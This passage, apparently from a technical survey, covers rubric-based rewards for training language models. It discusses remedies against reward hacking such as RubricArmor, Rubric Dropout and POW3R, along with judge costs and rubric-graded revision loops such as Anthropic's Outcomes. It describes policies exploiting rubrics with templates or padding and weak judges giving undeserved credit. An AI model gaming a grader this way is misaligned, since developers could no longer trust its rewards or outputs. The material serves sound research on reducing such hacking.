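The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until RubricArmor adds a check for that error. However, a policy might never make this mistake, and the attacker might miss the shortcuts that the policy does learn during training.

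The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the generator. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for those from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, which suggests that models are poor at criticizing a rubric in the abstract. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average on JudgeBench rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria. RubricArmor's gain on JudgeBench depended on the generator, at 11.5 points with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but 0.9 with GLM-5.1.

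The researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 WildChat prompts. The table gives their win rates on AlpacaEval, with length controlled.

| Training rubrics | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Written directly | 18.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 22.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| RubricArmor | 24.3 | 33.6 | 42.4 |

Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because hacked answers are often longer. They did not track whether training reward and answer quality diverged. They also acknowledge that the model confirming defects can make mistakes, which then enter the rubric. By default, a single model serves as attacker, defect checker, repairer and reviewer, so one error could pass every check.

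### New criteria from current answers

Another option is to add criteria during training, as the policy's faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this at every training step. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences between the paired answers that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed, and these are added to the human-written ones for that step.

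Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say so and get full marks, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The second addition is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues present it as worth rewarding. A criterion based on this difference would therefore reward a false statement.

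They justify adding criteria with a bound on the error in the training update:

error ≤ S × W

W is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, and S measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria weigh 10 in total and new ones account for 4 of that, W falls to 6. The bound assumes that every new criterion belongs on the true list, so it doesn't include the harm from a false one, such as the limewater criterion.

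Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way improved results by up to 8% over training with the same human rubrics left unchanged. The tests included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, GPQA, and held-out prompts with fixed human rubrics.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a research agent, a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. A rubric generator without search results may lack the information needed to write criteria for such answers. Shao, Asai and colleagues therefore run a web search on most of the training questions and give the results to GPT-4.1, which writes initial criteria that stay in use throughout training.

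At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's answers and search results and proposes more criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information the policy has newly found, and negative ones penalize bad behaviors, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. To limit the list, the method deletes added criteria on which all answers get the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps the top ones. Rubricon's pruning also favors criteria that separate answers, but it compares a strong model with a weak one before training.

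Ranking criteria by standard deviation makes the method more likely to cut one that catches a serious fault in a single answer. With 16 answers and yes/no verdicts, such a criterion has a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.50 for one that half the answers meet. The method also deletes the criterion against copying once the policy stops copying, because the criterion no longer separates answers. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again.

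Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain reflects the whole training stage, which also rewarded format, searching and citations, so it does not show how much the evolving criteria contributed.

### Training the generator and judge in turn

A good criterion is of little use if the judge misapplies it. Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train both the rubric generator and the judge, treating the rubric as an intermediate step towards the judge's verdict. The two models take turns training so that neither has to learn while the other is changing, and an analysis of the noise in the updates supports this schedule. The paper reports a 4.7% gain across benchmarks and better policies from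 both DPO-style and online training.

The benefit may not carry over to other judges. In the RubricArmor comparison, GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for every method, and rubrics from Rubric-ARM's 8-billion-parameter generator reached 68.5%, below the 70.1% for rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote directly. The generators also differ in size and training, so the change of judge is only one possible reason for the gap.

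### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues at Scale AI drop a random share of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step without editing any, and always keep at least three. They score all answers to a prompt on the same subset because GRPO compares their rewards with one another. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

This makes it harder for a policy to gain from a template that satisfies one easy criterion. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for good organization, with a weight of 3, and five for content, with a weight of 1 each. A template answer meets only the organization criterion, a substantive answer meets only three content criteria, and a third answer meets none. The table gives each answer's GRPO value with the full rubric and its average value over all 20 ways of keeping three of the six criteria.

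| Answer | Full rubric | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| Template | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Substantive | +0.71 | +0.63 |
| Meets nothing | −1.41 | −0.91 |

Half the time, the organization criterion is missing, and the template scores no higher than the answer that meets no criteria. The substantive answer still earns points then, because at least one of its three criteria remains. Both answers' average scores fall from 3 points to 1.5. The template's advantage falls further only because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even a one-point lead into a large advantage when no other answer has points.

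The researchers analyze the advantage only before that division. At that stage, dropout shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same proportion and adds noise, especially when the advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. They call this explanation an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. Suppose three such criteria all reward organization and the dropout rate is 50%. Independent dropout would remove all three only one time in eight, so at least one would usually remain, while Block Dropout removes all three half the time.

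The table shows scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over steps 400 to 600. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge.

| Policy | Hard HealthBench: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | ResearchQA: full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

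The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing than those on the medical prompts, where the 4-billion-parameter run with 50% dropout scored 26.2 the first time but 23.1 when repeated, no better than the full rubric. Block Dropout added 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout.

Dropout mostly helps when a policy trains for too long. The largest policy's ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and then fell by about 22 points, while with half the criteria dropped it peaked at 69.8 and then fell by about 16. Stopping at the best checkpoint would therefore help more than dropout, but a developer would need a better signal than the training reward to identify that checkpoint.

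### More weight on criteria the policy can learn

If every answer in a GRPO group meets a criterion, or none does, that criterion cannot affect the update. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that about half of all criteria were in this state for two untrained policies, including about half of those that humans weighted most heavily. Their method, POW3R, shifts weight to criteria on which the answers differ.

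For each criterion, POW3R divides the standard deviation of its verdicts by the weighted average standard deviation for criteria in the same category, such as completeness. It averages this ratio with 1 and limits the result to between 0.67 and 1.5. The criterion's training weight moves gradually towards its human weight multiplied by this result. The example below shows where the weights of three criteria in one category would settle if the pass rates stayed the same.

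| Answers that meet the criterion | Human weight | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 5 | 3.35 |
| 8 of 16 | 3 | 4.50 |
| 1 of 16 | 3 | 3.26 |

The update changes because the second criterion now counts 1.4 times as much as the third. Lowering the first criterion's weight would have no effect if this were the only category, since that criterion adds the same amount to every answer. With several categories, lowering it gives this category more influence, because less of the category's fixed share goes to a criterion that can't distinguish answers.

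Evaluation still uses rubric scores based on human weights, and POW3R had the highest of these scores for all six policies. It had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, which also cover the share of answers that met every required criterion and outside benchmarks of image questions. On hard HealthBench prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 28.0 before training, 29.6 after training with a plain weighted sum and 32.7 after training with POW3R. In one setting, POW3R reached the same scores as the fixed weights in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In a separate comparison, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also finds that POW3R scores about 0.9 points higher than plain GRPO on rubrics.

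In the Rubric Dropout experiments, by contrast, POW3R scored 27.0 on the medical prompts late in training, below the 28.2 for unmodified rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini gave more undeserved credit. Yang and colleagues suggest that answers may differ most on the criteria that the policy is just learning to exploit. Their version lacked POW3R's category balancing and gradual updates, and Tyagi and colleagues had trained with a newer judge, GPT-5.4-nano. POW3R relies on different verdicts reflecting real differences between answers, which is less likely with a weak judge.

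POW3R also gets no training signal from a criterion that no answer meets. *RuACT* (2026) adds guidance from a teacher model for such criteria.

### Were the remedies tested without a rubric?

Most of them were, though in the comparisons of open-ended answers the judges were language models.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Test without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| *Chasing the Tail* | A model that can tell which differences between good answers matter | GPT-4.1's preferences |
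| RubricArmor | An attacker that anticipates the policy's shortcuts | AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Informative differences between current and earlier answers | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA |
| DR Tulu | Useful search results and varied answers | None of the four main benchmarks |
| Rubric-ARM | A generator and judge that stay together | Labeled pairs of answers, but only for the rubrics |
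| Rubric Dropout | Shortcuts that satisfy only a few criteria | None |
| POW3R | Verdicts that track quality | Image questions with short answers |

*Chasing the Tail* has the most direct test of reward hacking, because it tracks preference judgments made without a rubric over long training runs. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and made those judgments, a design Zhang and colleagues chose to isolate the effect of the sample answers. The test shows that refinement brings a rubric closer to GPT-4.1's preferences, which may not match what users want. The HealthBench gains are some evidence of a wider benefit.

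RubricArmor's test is more independent, since a Gemini model wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 judged the results. POW3R's advantage was small on four short-answer image benchmarks, where it scored between 0.1 points lower and 1.6 points higher than the plain weighted sum. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, Claude graded with rubrics throughout, so the results show that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but not that people would prefer the answers.

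### Drift and auditing

When criteria depend on the policy's answers, mistakes can feed back into training. Shan and Shao warn that rubrics which evolve with the policy risk creating feedback loops, drifting from their purpose, and depending on the judge. For instance, a false criterion about limewater would make the false statement more common in the policy's answers, giving the generator more chances to derive the same criterion from them.

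Comparisons also miss faults that all the answers share. If every answer gets slightly more long-winded at each step, a comparison with the previous step's policy shows almost no difference, but a comparison with the original model would show the accumulated change. Rezaei and colleagues found that the previous policy worked about as well as the original model for these comparisons, or better, but benchmark scores may not reveal slow drift.

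Methods differ in how much they hold fixed. Online Rubrics Elicitation keeps all the human criteria, and DR Tulu keeps its initial ones. *SERPO* (2026) revises criteria using archives of the policy's good and bad answers, but keeps the generator and judge fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains the rubric generator with GRPO.

Under *SERPO*, even the meaning of a score changes during training, because the method rescales each criterion so that the average bad answer gets 0 and the average good answer gets 1. If those averages are 0.4 and 0.8, an answer with a raw score of 0.6 gets 0.5. If they later rise to 0.6 and 0.9, the same answer gets 0. An auditor would need the archives from each step to interpret a reward.

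The number of criteria also makes human review difficult. One of Rezaei and colleagues' training sets has 1,500 prompts with 15,528 human-written criteria. At about eight new criteria per prompt on each of three passes, training would add some 36,000 more, each used for only one step. People could review a sample, but could hardly review them all before they affected the policy.

Rubrics repaired before training are easier to audit because experts can read the final list. Rubric Dropout and POW3R also keep the original list. Rubric Dropout uses the prompt's ID and the step number to determine which criteria to remove, so an auditor can reconstruct any reward. POW3R limits how far a weight can move. Several of these methods also evaluate the policy on fixed human criteria, which can reveal drift only in the qualities those criteria cover.

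## What do per-prompt criteria cost?

Per-prompt criteria add three costs to training: writing a rubric for each prompt, judging answers against it, and having people review the criteria and verdicts if the developer wants assurance that they are sound. Experts' time is by far the largest expense, but when a model writes the criteria, most of the cost comes from judging answers.

### Writing by experts

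Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProfBench* that experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, an expert devised the prompt, wrote 15 to 60 criteria and graded answers from three models. The rubrics average about 31 criteria, so each criterion accounts for 20 to 40 minutes of work. This excludes the time of reviewers, who then marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. The experts often earned more per hour than full-time employees in their fields. At an assumed $60 an hour, a task would cost $600 to $1,200 before review.

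Other projects have needed more people. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote about 185 criteria each. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, 182 experts wrote 19,356 criteria, about 106 each. An independent group of experts then tested the rubrics' reliability.

Writing rubrics for the 130,000 instructions used in RLCF would take 650 to 1,300 years of full-time work at ProfBench's pace. Rubrics for ordinary prompts would take less time, because ProfBench's tasks call for reports of several pages. But even at half an hour per rubric, writing them all would take more than 30 years.

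### Writing by a model

A model can draft a rubric in a single call. The more elaborate methods cost more because they test their criteria on sample answers. Rubricon, the pipeline of Tkachenko and colleagues, starts with five drafts of about 20.6 criteria each. A judge checks every criterion against eight sample answers, three times over:

5 × 20.6 × 8 × 3 ≈ 2,470 checks

That is for one prompt, and each check is a separate call. The new criteria Rubricon writes in its first round of refinement need about 170 more calls.

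ProfBench's judging costs allow a rough estimate. Grading half of its data, about 3,700 verdicts, cost $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, or about 1.1 cents and 0.014 cents per verdict. At those rates, 2,470 checks for one prompt would cost about $28 with Gemini and 34 cents with GPT-OSS. Both figures are far below an expert's pay for the same rubric, but for 130,000 prompts the totals would be about $3.6 million and $44,000.

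This testing can take more checks than judging answers during training. On HealthBench prompts, where the drafts are a little shorter, Rubricon's first step takes about 2,160 checks per prompt. Tkachenko and colleagues then trained a policy for eight passes, with eight answers per prompt in each pass and 23.4 criteria per rubric. At one verdict per criterion for each answer, that training would take about 1,500 verdicts per prompt.

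Some of the checks look unnecessary. The judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs, so asking it three times rarely changes the result. Choosing among five drafts also barely improved the rubrics. Using one draft and one verdict per check would take only about 165 checks, but this version would need separate testing because pruning relies on the same verdicts.

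### Checking during training

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the medical rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Judging each criterion separately would take 120 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 for one overall rating per answer. One pass over their roughly 20,000 medical prompts would take 2.4 million verdicts. At ProfBench's prices, that would cost about $27,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or $330 with GPT-OSS-120B.

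Longer rubrics quickly increase the number of verdicts a judge must give. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues planned five passes over 12,519 medical prompts with 16 answers each, or about a million answers. A sample of their rubrics averages 26 criteria, which implies about 26 million verdicts. The judge graded all the criteria for an answer in one call, so they needed only about a million calls, the same number as for one overall rating per answer.

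The cost falls less than the number of calls, because the judge still has to read every criterion and write a verdict on it. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, a criterion has 30, and a verdict takes one token, or 40 with an explanation. Suppose also that written tokens cost five times as much as read ones. The table compares the cost of grading 26 criteria with the cost of one overall rating, ignoring the instructions and the user's prompt.

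| Method | Calls | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1 | 1.0 |
| All criteria together, verdicts only | 1 | 1.9 |
| All criteria together, with explanations | 1 | 6.9 |
| Separate calls, with a discount for rereading the answer | 26 | 4.4 |
| Separate calls at full price | 26 | 26.8 |

The discount comes from caching, in which the provider stores the results of processing text that several calls share. The example assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the usual price. Wang and colleagues say caching can cut a judge's total cost by up to the same proportion when most of that cost comes from reading. Separate calls that each return a one-word verdict can therefore cost less than a single call that returns explanations.

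Grading all criteria together seems to do little harm to accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade medical criteria one at a time, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. On the same test, their weak and strong training judges differed by 3.9 points. But average agreement doesn't show whether a judge grades all 26 criteria more leniently when an answer seems good overall.

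### Grading time in RLCF

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues measured how long RLCF's grading took on eight H100 processors as they varied the number of scores per checklist item. Training the policy on the same kind of machine took about three hours.

| Scores per item | Hours of grading | Multiple of training time |
|---|---|---|
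| 3 | 32 | 11 |
| 5 | 40 | 13 |
| 10 | 72 | 24 |
| 25 | 92 | 31 |

Sampling 25 scores instead of 3 produces about eight times as many samples but takes less than three times as long, probably because the judge reads each item and answer once and then produces several scores. For the same reason, taking fewer samples saves only a limited amount of time. Viswanathan and colleagues consider the full method too expensive for many practitioners.

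Taking fewer scores mainly made the policy worse at following restrictions on content and situation. The full method had improved the policy most on content, so taking fewer scores loses some of its largest gain. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a noisy score is usually good enough, but that difficult, ambiguous requirements need a more stable one. A developer could take three scores for an item such as "Is the text in Spanish?" and keep 25 for items that require interpretation.

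RLCF can also reuse its grades, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. GRPO needs new verdicts for new answers throughout training.

### Cheap judges and reliable judges

A cheap judge can waste the rest of the budget if the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Each of the main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half. Before training, they compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. In this comparison, undeserved credit is the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a criterion that the majority rejected.

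| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Undeserved credit | Science: agreement | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which helps explain why weak judges remain common. But size and price don't predict a judge's reliability well. GPT-OSS-20B, with about a sixth of the parameters of GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority almost as often. On ProfBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.2% of the cost. Tkachenko and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini matched experts' verdicts about as well as three larger models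 did. Testing several judges on a few thousand labeled verdicts costs little compared with a failed training run.

Judging is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If judging followed that trend, the $27,000 pass over the medical prompts would cost about $2,100 after one year and $160 after two. But their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and rates differ widely between tasks. The annual declines collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold for token prices at some levels of performance.

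The fall in prices also applies to a fixed level of performance. As policies improve, their mistakes become harder to spot, so developers may have to spend some of the savings on better judges. Experts' pay isn't falling in the same way, so human work will probably make up a growing share of the total cost.

### Review by people

Tkachenko and colleagues say that reviewing a generated rubric takes experts far less time than writing one. The saving depends on the rubric's length, and Rubricon's rubrics are longer than the experts' own. On HealthBench they average 23.4 criteria, compared with 14.7 for the physicians' rubrics. On a set of consumer tasks they average 25.0, compared with 7.4 for the experts'. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each criterion, reviewing the 1,204 HealthBench rubrics used in training would take about 940 hours.

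For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria, or about 455 each. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight reviewed. The final rubrics include later changes that did not go through another round of human review.

Checking the judge against human labels adds to the cost. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents each. To test its verdicts, ten annotators with PhD-level training labeled 3,695 criteria from 12 reports. Two annotators labeled each criterion independently, and a third settled disagreements. If each label took two minutes and annotators earned $60 an hour, the initial labels alone would cost about $15,000, more than 20 times what the judge cost for all 2,304 reports.

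### Fixed criteria and reward models

Developers write and review fixed criteria only once. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers used these explanations to derive four weighted criteria, such as keeping important names and numbers, and applied them to 79,000 training questions.

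At ten minutes per rewrite, the experts' work would take 17 hours, about as long as one ProfBench task. The trained model found a document with the answer among its top three results for 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% both for the original questions and for a model trained without the experts' criteria. Fixed criteria suit this case because every prompt poses the same task. They save less work on checking, since a judge still has to grade every answer.

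Training a reward model typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, although developers can often download an existing model instead. Running one takes relatively little computing, because it reads each answer once and returns a number. The two reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues compared with RLCF have 27 and 8 billion parameters, and the computing needed to read a text grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. On the Spanish translation prompt, which has three checklist items including the fixed requirement, RLCF's 72-billion-parameter judge reads each answer three times. This takes about 8 times as much computing as the larger reward model and 27 times as much as the smaller one, not counting the 25 scores the judge then writes for each item.

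### When a rubric repays its cost

The more answers a rubric grades, the less its writing adds to the cost of each one:

cost per answer = W / N + C

The cost of grading an answer is the cost of writing and reviewing the rubric, divided by the number of answers it grades, plus the cost of checking that answer. In the setup of Mahmoud and colleagues, a run has 80 answers per prompt, 16 in each of five passes. A $600 expert rubric would add $7.50 per answer, while checking an answer against 26 criteria with Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost 29 cents. The rubric would have to be used in about 26 runs before its writing cost per answer fell to the cost of checking. If GPT-OSS-120B did all the judging, the 34 cents for Rubricon's first step would add 0.4 cents per answer within a single run, about the same as checking.

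Spreading the cost of a rubric is worthwhile only if the rubric also produces a better policy. Gunjal and colleagues got no better results from physicians' rubrics than from rubrics that a model wrote with access to reference answers, although experts also spent time on those answers. Expert rubrics are easier to justify in benchmarks, where one rubric can grade many models. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 models on ProfBench.

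Reuse has limits, because a criterion that every new model meets still costs money to check but no longer helps distinguish between answers. Methods that add criteria during training gain little from reuse. In Online Rubrics Elicitation, each new criterion is used for only one step, so new criteria must be written and paid for each time the prompt comes up.

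## Can a training criterion also work as a control when the model is used?

A rubric would be more useful to developers if people could also use its criteria as settings when they run the trained model. Ordinary rubric training doesn't allow this, because the policy never sees the rubric. Developers have found several ways to make it possible, most of which don't require rubric training.

### Why a reward is not yet a control

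In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the policy only the user's message during training and showed the criteria only to the judge. Bhattarai and colleagues deliberately separate what the policy sees from what the judge sees. Their judge can also consult a source passage, so the policy has to learn to answer well without material it won't have when it is used.

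The policy therefore learns general habits. Thousands of rubrics like the one for the bicarbonate question might teach it to explain why doctors give only part of a dose at first. A nurse who knows the reason and wants only the figure can't switch that criterion off, because it is no longer a separate item. She can ask for a shorter answer, but the rubric rewards did not teach the policy to respond to such requests.

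Users can also write criteria into the prompt. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this in their measurements, and told the model to stay truthful and safe if a criterion required otherwise, even the untrained model scored far higher. But those rubrics listed facts that a good answer should contain, and someone who asks how much bicarbonate to give can't write the criterion "recommends 150 mEq". Users can more easily write criteria about an answer's form or emphasis.

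Showing criteria to the policy during training doesn't necessarily make them work as a control when the model is used, either. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a written rubric to the prompt during DPO. All pairs include it for the first tenth of training, about half do at the midpoint, and none do in the last tenth. The preferred answer in a pair stays the same with or without the rubric, so the policy doesn't learn from this data to change its behavior when the criteria change. RuscaRL, covered in the survey by Chen and colleagues, also fades rubrics out of the prompt, so that the policy doesn't come to depend on them.

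### Training the policy to follow criteria

Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, makes the preferred answer depend on the criteria:

1. Gallego starts with a rubric for a style, such as fragmented and absurd writing.
2. A strong model writes answers to a task that aim for a low, moderate or extremely high score on the rubric.
3. The model condenses each combination of rubric and target score into an instruction of two or three sentences.
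4. Each pair of answers enters the DPO data twice, with opposite labels. An absurd film review is the better answer under the instruction to be absurd, and a conventional review is the better one under the instruction to be conventional.

A policy can fit both entries only if its answer depends on the instruction. To test the result, Gallego had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score answers from 0 to 100 against the full rubric. A score up to 40 counted as low, one above 92.5 as extremely high, and anything between as moderate. The table shows how often the answers matched the requested level.

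| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63% | 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 60% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 52% | 78% |
| Phi-4-14B | 68% | 77% |

About one answer in five still missed the requested level after training, even though the moderate band covers more than half the scale. The models were better at putting answers in the right order. The rank correlation between the requested level and the judge's score was already 0.74 to 0.92 before training, and it rose to 0.88 to 0.93 afterward.

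The training data had only 900 samples, built from four rubrics, and the test instructions came from the same rubrics. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the policy would follow a criterion it had never seen, which it would need to do if each prompt had its own criterion as a control. Gallego leaves multi-attribute instructions to future work.

Another possible starting point is Think-with-Rubrics, described in the survey by Chen and colleagues. The model writes criteria for the task and then follows them in its answer. A product could pause between the two steps and let the user edit the criteria.

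### Choosing among several answers

A developer can also apply a rubric to a model that was not trained to follow it. The model writes several answers, a judge scores them against the rubric, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Choosing from 4 answers raised the score by an average of 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2, slightly more than twice as much. A stronger judge did the final scoring, but it also used rubrics. The gains therefore show that the chosen answers met more criteria, but they don't show that users would prefer those answers.

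Selecting among sampled answers works only if at least one meets the criterion. If the model meets it 5% of the time and each answer is independent, a set of 4 answers includes a suitable one 19% of the time, and a set of 40 does 87% of the time. Training can improve these odds. Gallego found that a trained Mistral-Nemo-12B reached a given rubric score with far fewer samples than the original model.

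The judge must also be able to tell the answers apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers, where the best has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. The choice is also random if every answer passes a checklist.

Choosing from a larger set is harder than comparing two answers. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to find the one sound attempt among four to seven flawed ones. Some of that drop is expected because random guessing also does worse with more options.

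A system can save money by stopping at the first attempt that scores above a threshold. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a scoring model partly on rubric features that describe how agents behave. Using this model to choose the best of eight attempts gave a 73.8% success rate, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Stopping early took 1.35 attempts on average and gave a gain similar to that of a scoring model trained on success alone. The rubric features are the same for every task, so the result supports selection in general more than selection by per-prompt criteria.

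### Grading and revising with Outcomes

A system can also tell the model what to fix, instead of sampling until an answer fits. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this approach with a single revision. The judge read the answer and the rubric and chose one to three improvements from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote feedback in a separate call without the rubric, so it could not copy facts from the criteria. The revised answers scored higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

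Anthropic sells a longer version of this loop. Its Outcomes feature, part of a service for running AI agents, entered public beta in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, explain the steps:

1. The developer writes a description of the deliverable for the agent and a rubric for the grader.
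2. The agent produces a draft.
3. A grader, which uses the same model and tools as the agent, checks the draft against the rubric. It works in its own context and can't see the agent's reasoning.
4. If the draft fails, the agent receives the grader's explanation and revises. A fresh grader then checks the whole draft again.

The limit is 3 iterations by default and 20 at most. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the feature's documentation, lists five possible results.

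| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | The draft meets the rubric, and the agent stops |
| Needs revision | The agent starts another round |
| Maximum iterations reached | The agent stops without having passed, and no further grading takes place |
| Failed | The rubric doesn't apply to the deliverable, for example because it contradicts the description |
| Interrupted | The developer stopped the work |

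A run that reaches the limit can still leave a finished-looking file, so the developer has to check the result before using it.

Anthropic reports that agents using Outcomes succeeded at tasks more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop. The improvement was as much as 10 points and was greatest on the most difficult tasks. On internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement gives no baseline scores or sample sizes, and it's unclear whether the standard loop was given as much compute.

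The documentation warns that vague criteria produce "noisy evaluations". It recommends a criterion such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". Nowicki and Bhat warn more specifically that a grader with a loose rubric tends to approve everything. If the rubric asks only whether a report covers electricity demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the report without opening a source. They recommend requiring evidence, such as a figure in dollars per kilowatt, and telling the grader what to ignore so that it doesn't keep raising minor points of style.

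### A run with three rounds of grading

Nowicki and Bhat demonstrate the loop with a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The rubric has seven items on coverage and requires the grader to open every cited page, find the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim.

The first draft failed on two items. It gave no figure for demand charges, and it cited a news article for the losses of the charging company EVgo, although the rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The second draft cited a document on the SEC's website, but the grader rejected it because it was a press release. The third draft cited the annual report and passed. The run took just under 13 minutes.

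The grader caught a distinction that many human reviewers would miss, but the draft it approved still seems to break the rubric in two ways. The rubric requires the company's most recent annual or quarterly report. The run took place in May 2026, but the draft cites the report for 2024, even though listed US companies file every quarter. The quoted words must also support the claim, but the quotation for EVgo's loss of $126.7 million is only the heading of a financial table. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common judging error in training was also to accept a compound criterion when only part of it was met. A verdict of "satisfied" therefore doesn't guarantee that the draft meets every requirement, even with a separate grader and a detailed rubric.

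### LangChain's rubric component

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a similar loop that works with models from different companies. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* describes the component, RubricMiddleware, which is also in beta. The developer sends a rubric with the request, and the agent revises its work until the work meets the rubric or the agent reaches the limit, again 3 iterations by default. The possible results are much the same as in Outcomes, with an extra one for grader errors such as a timeout.

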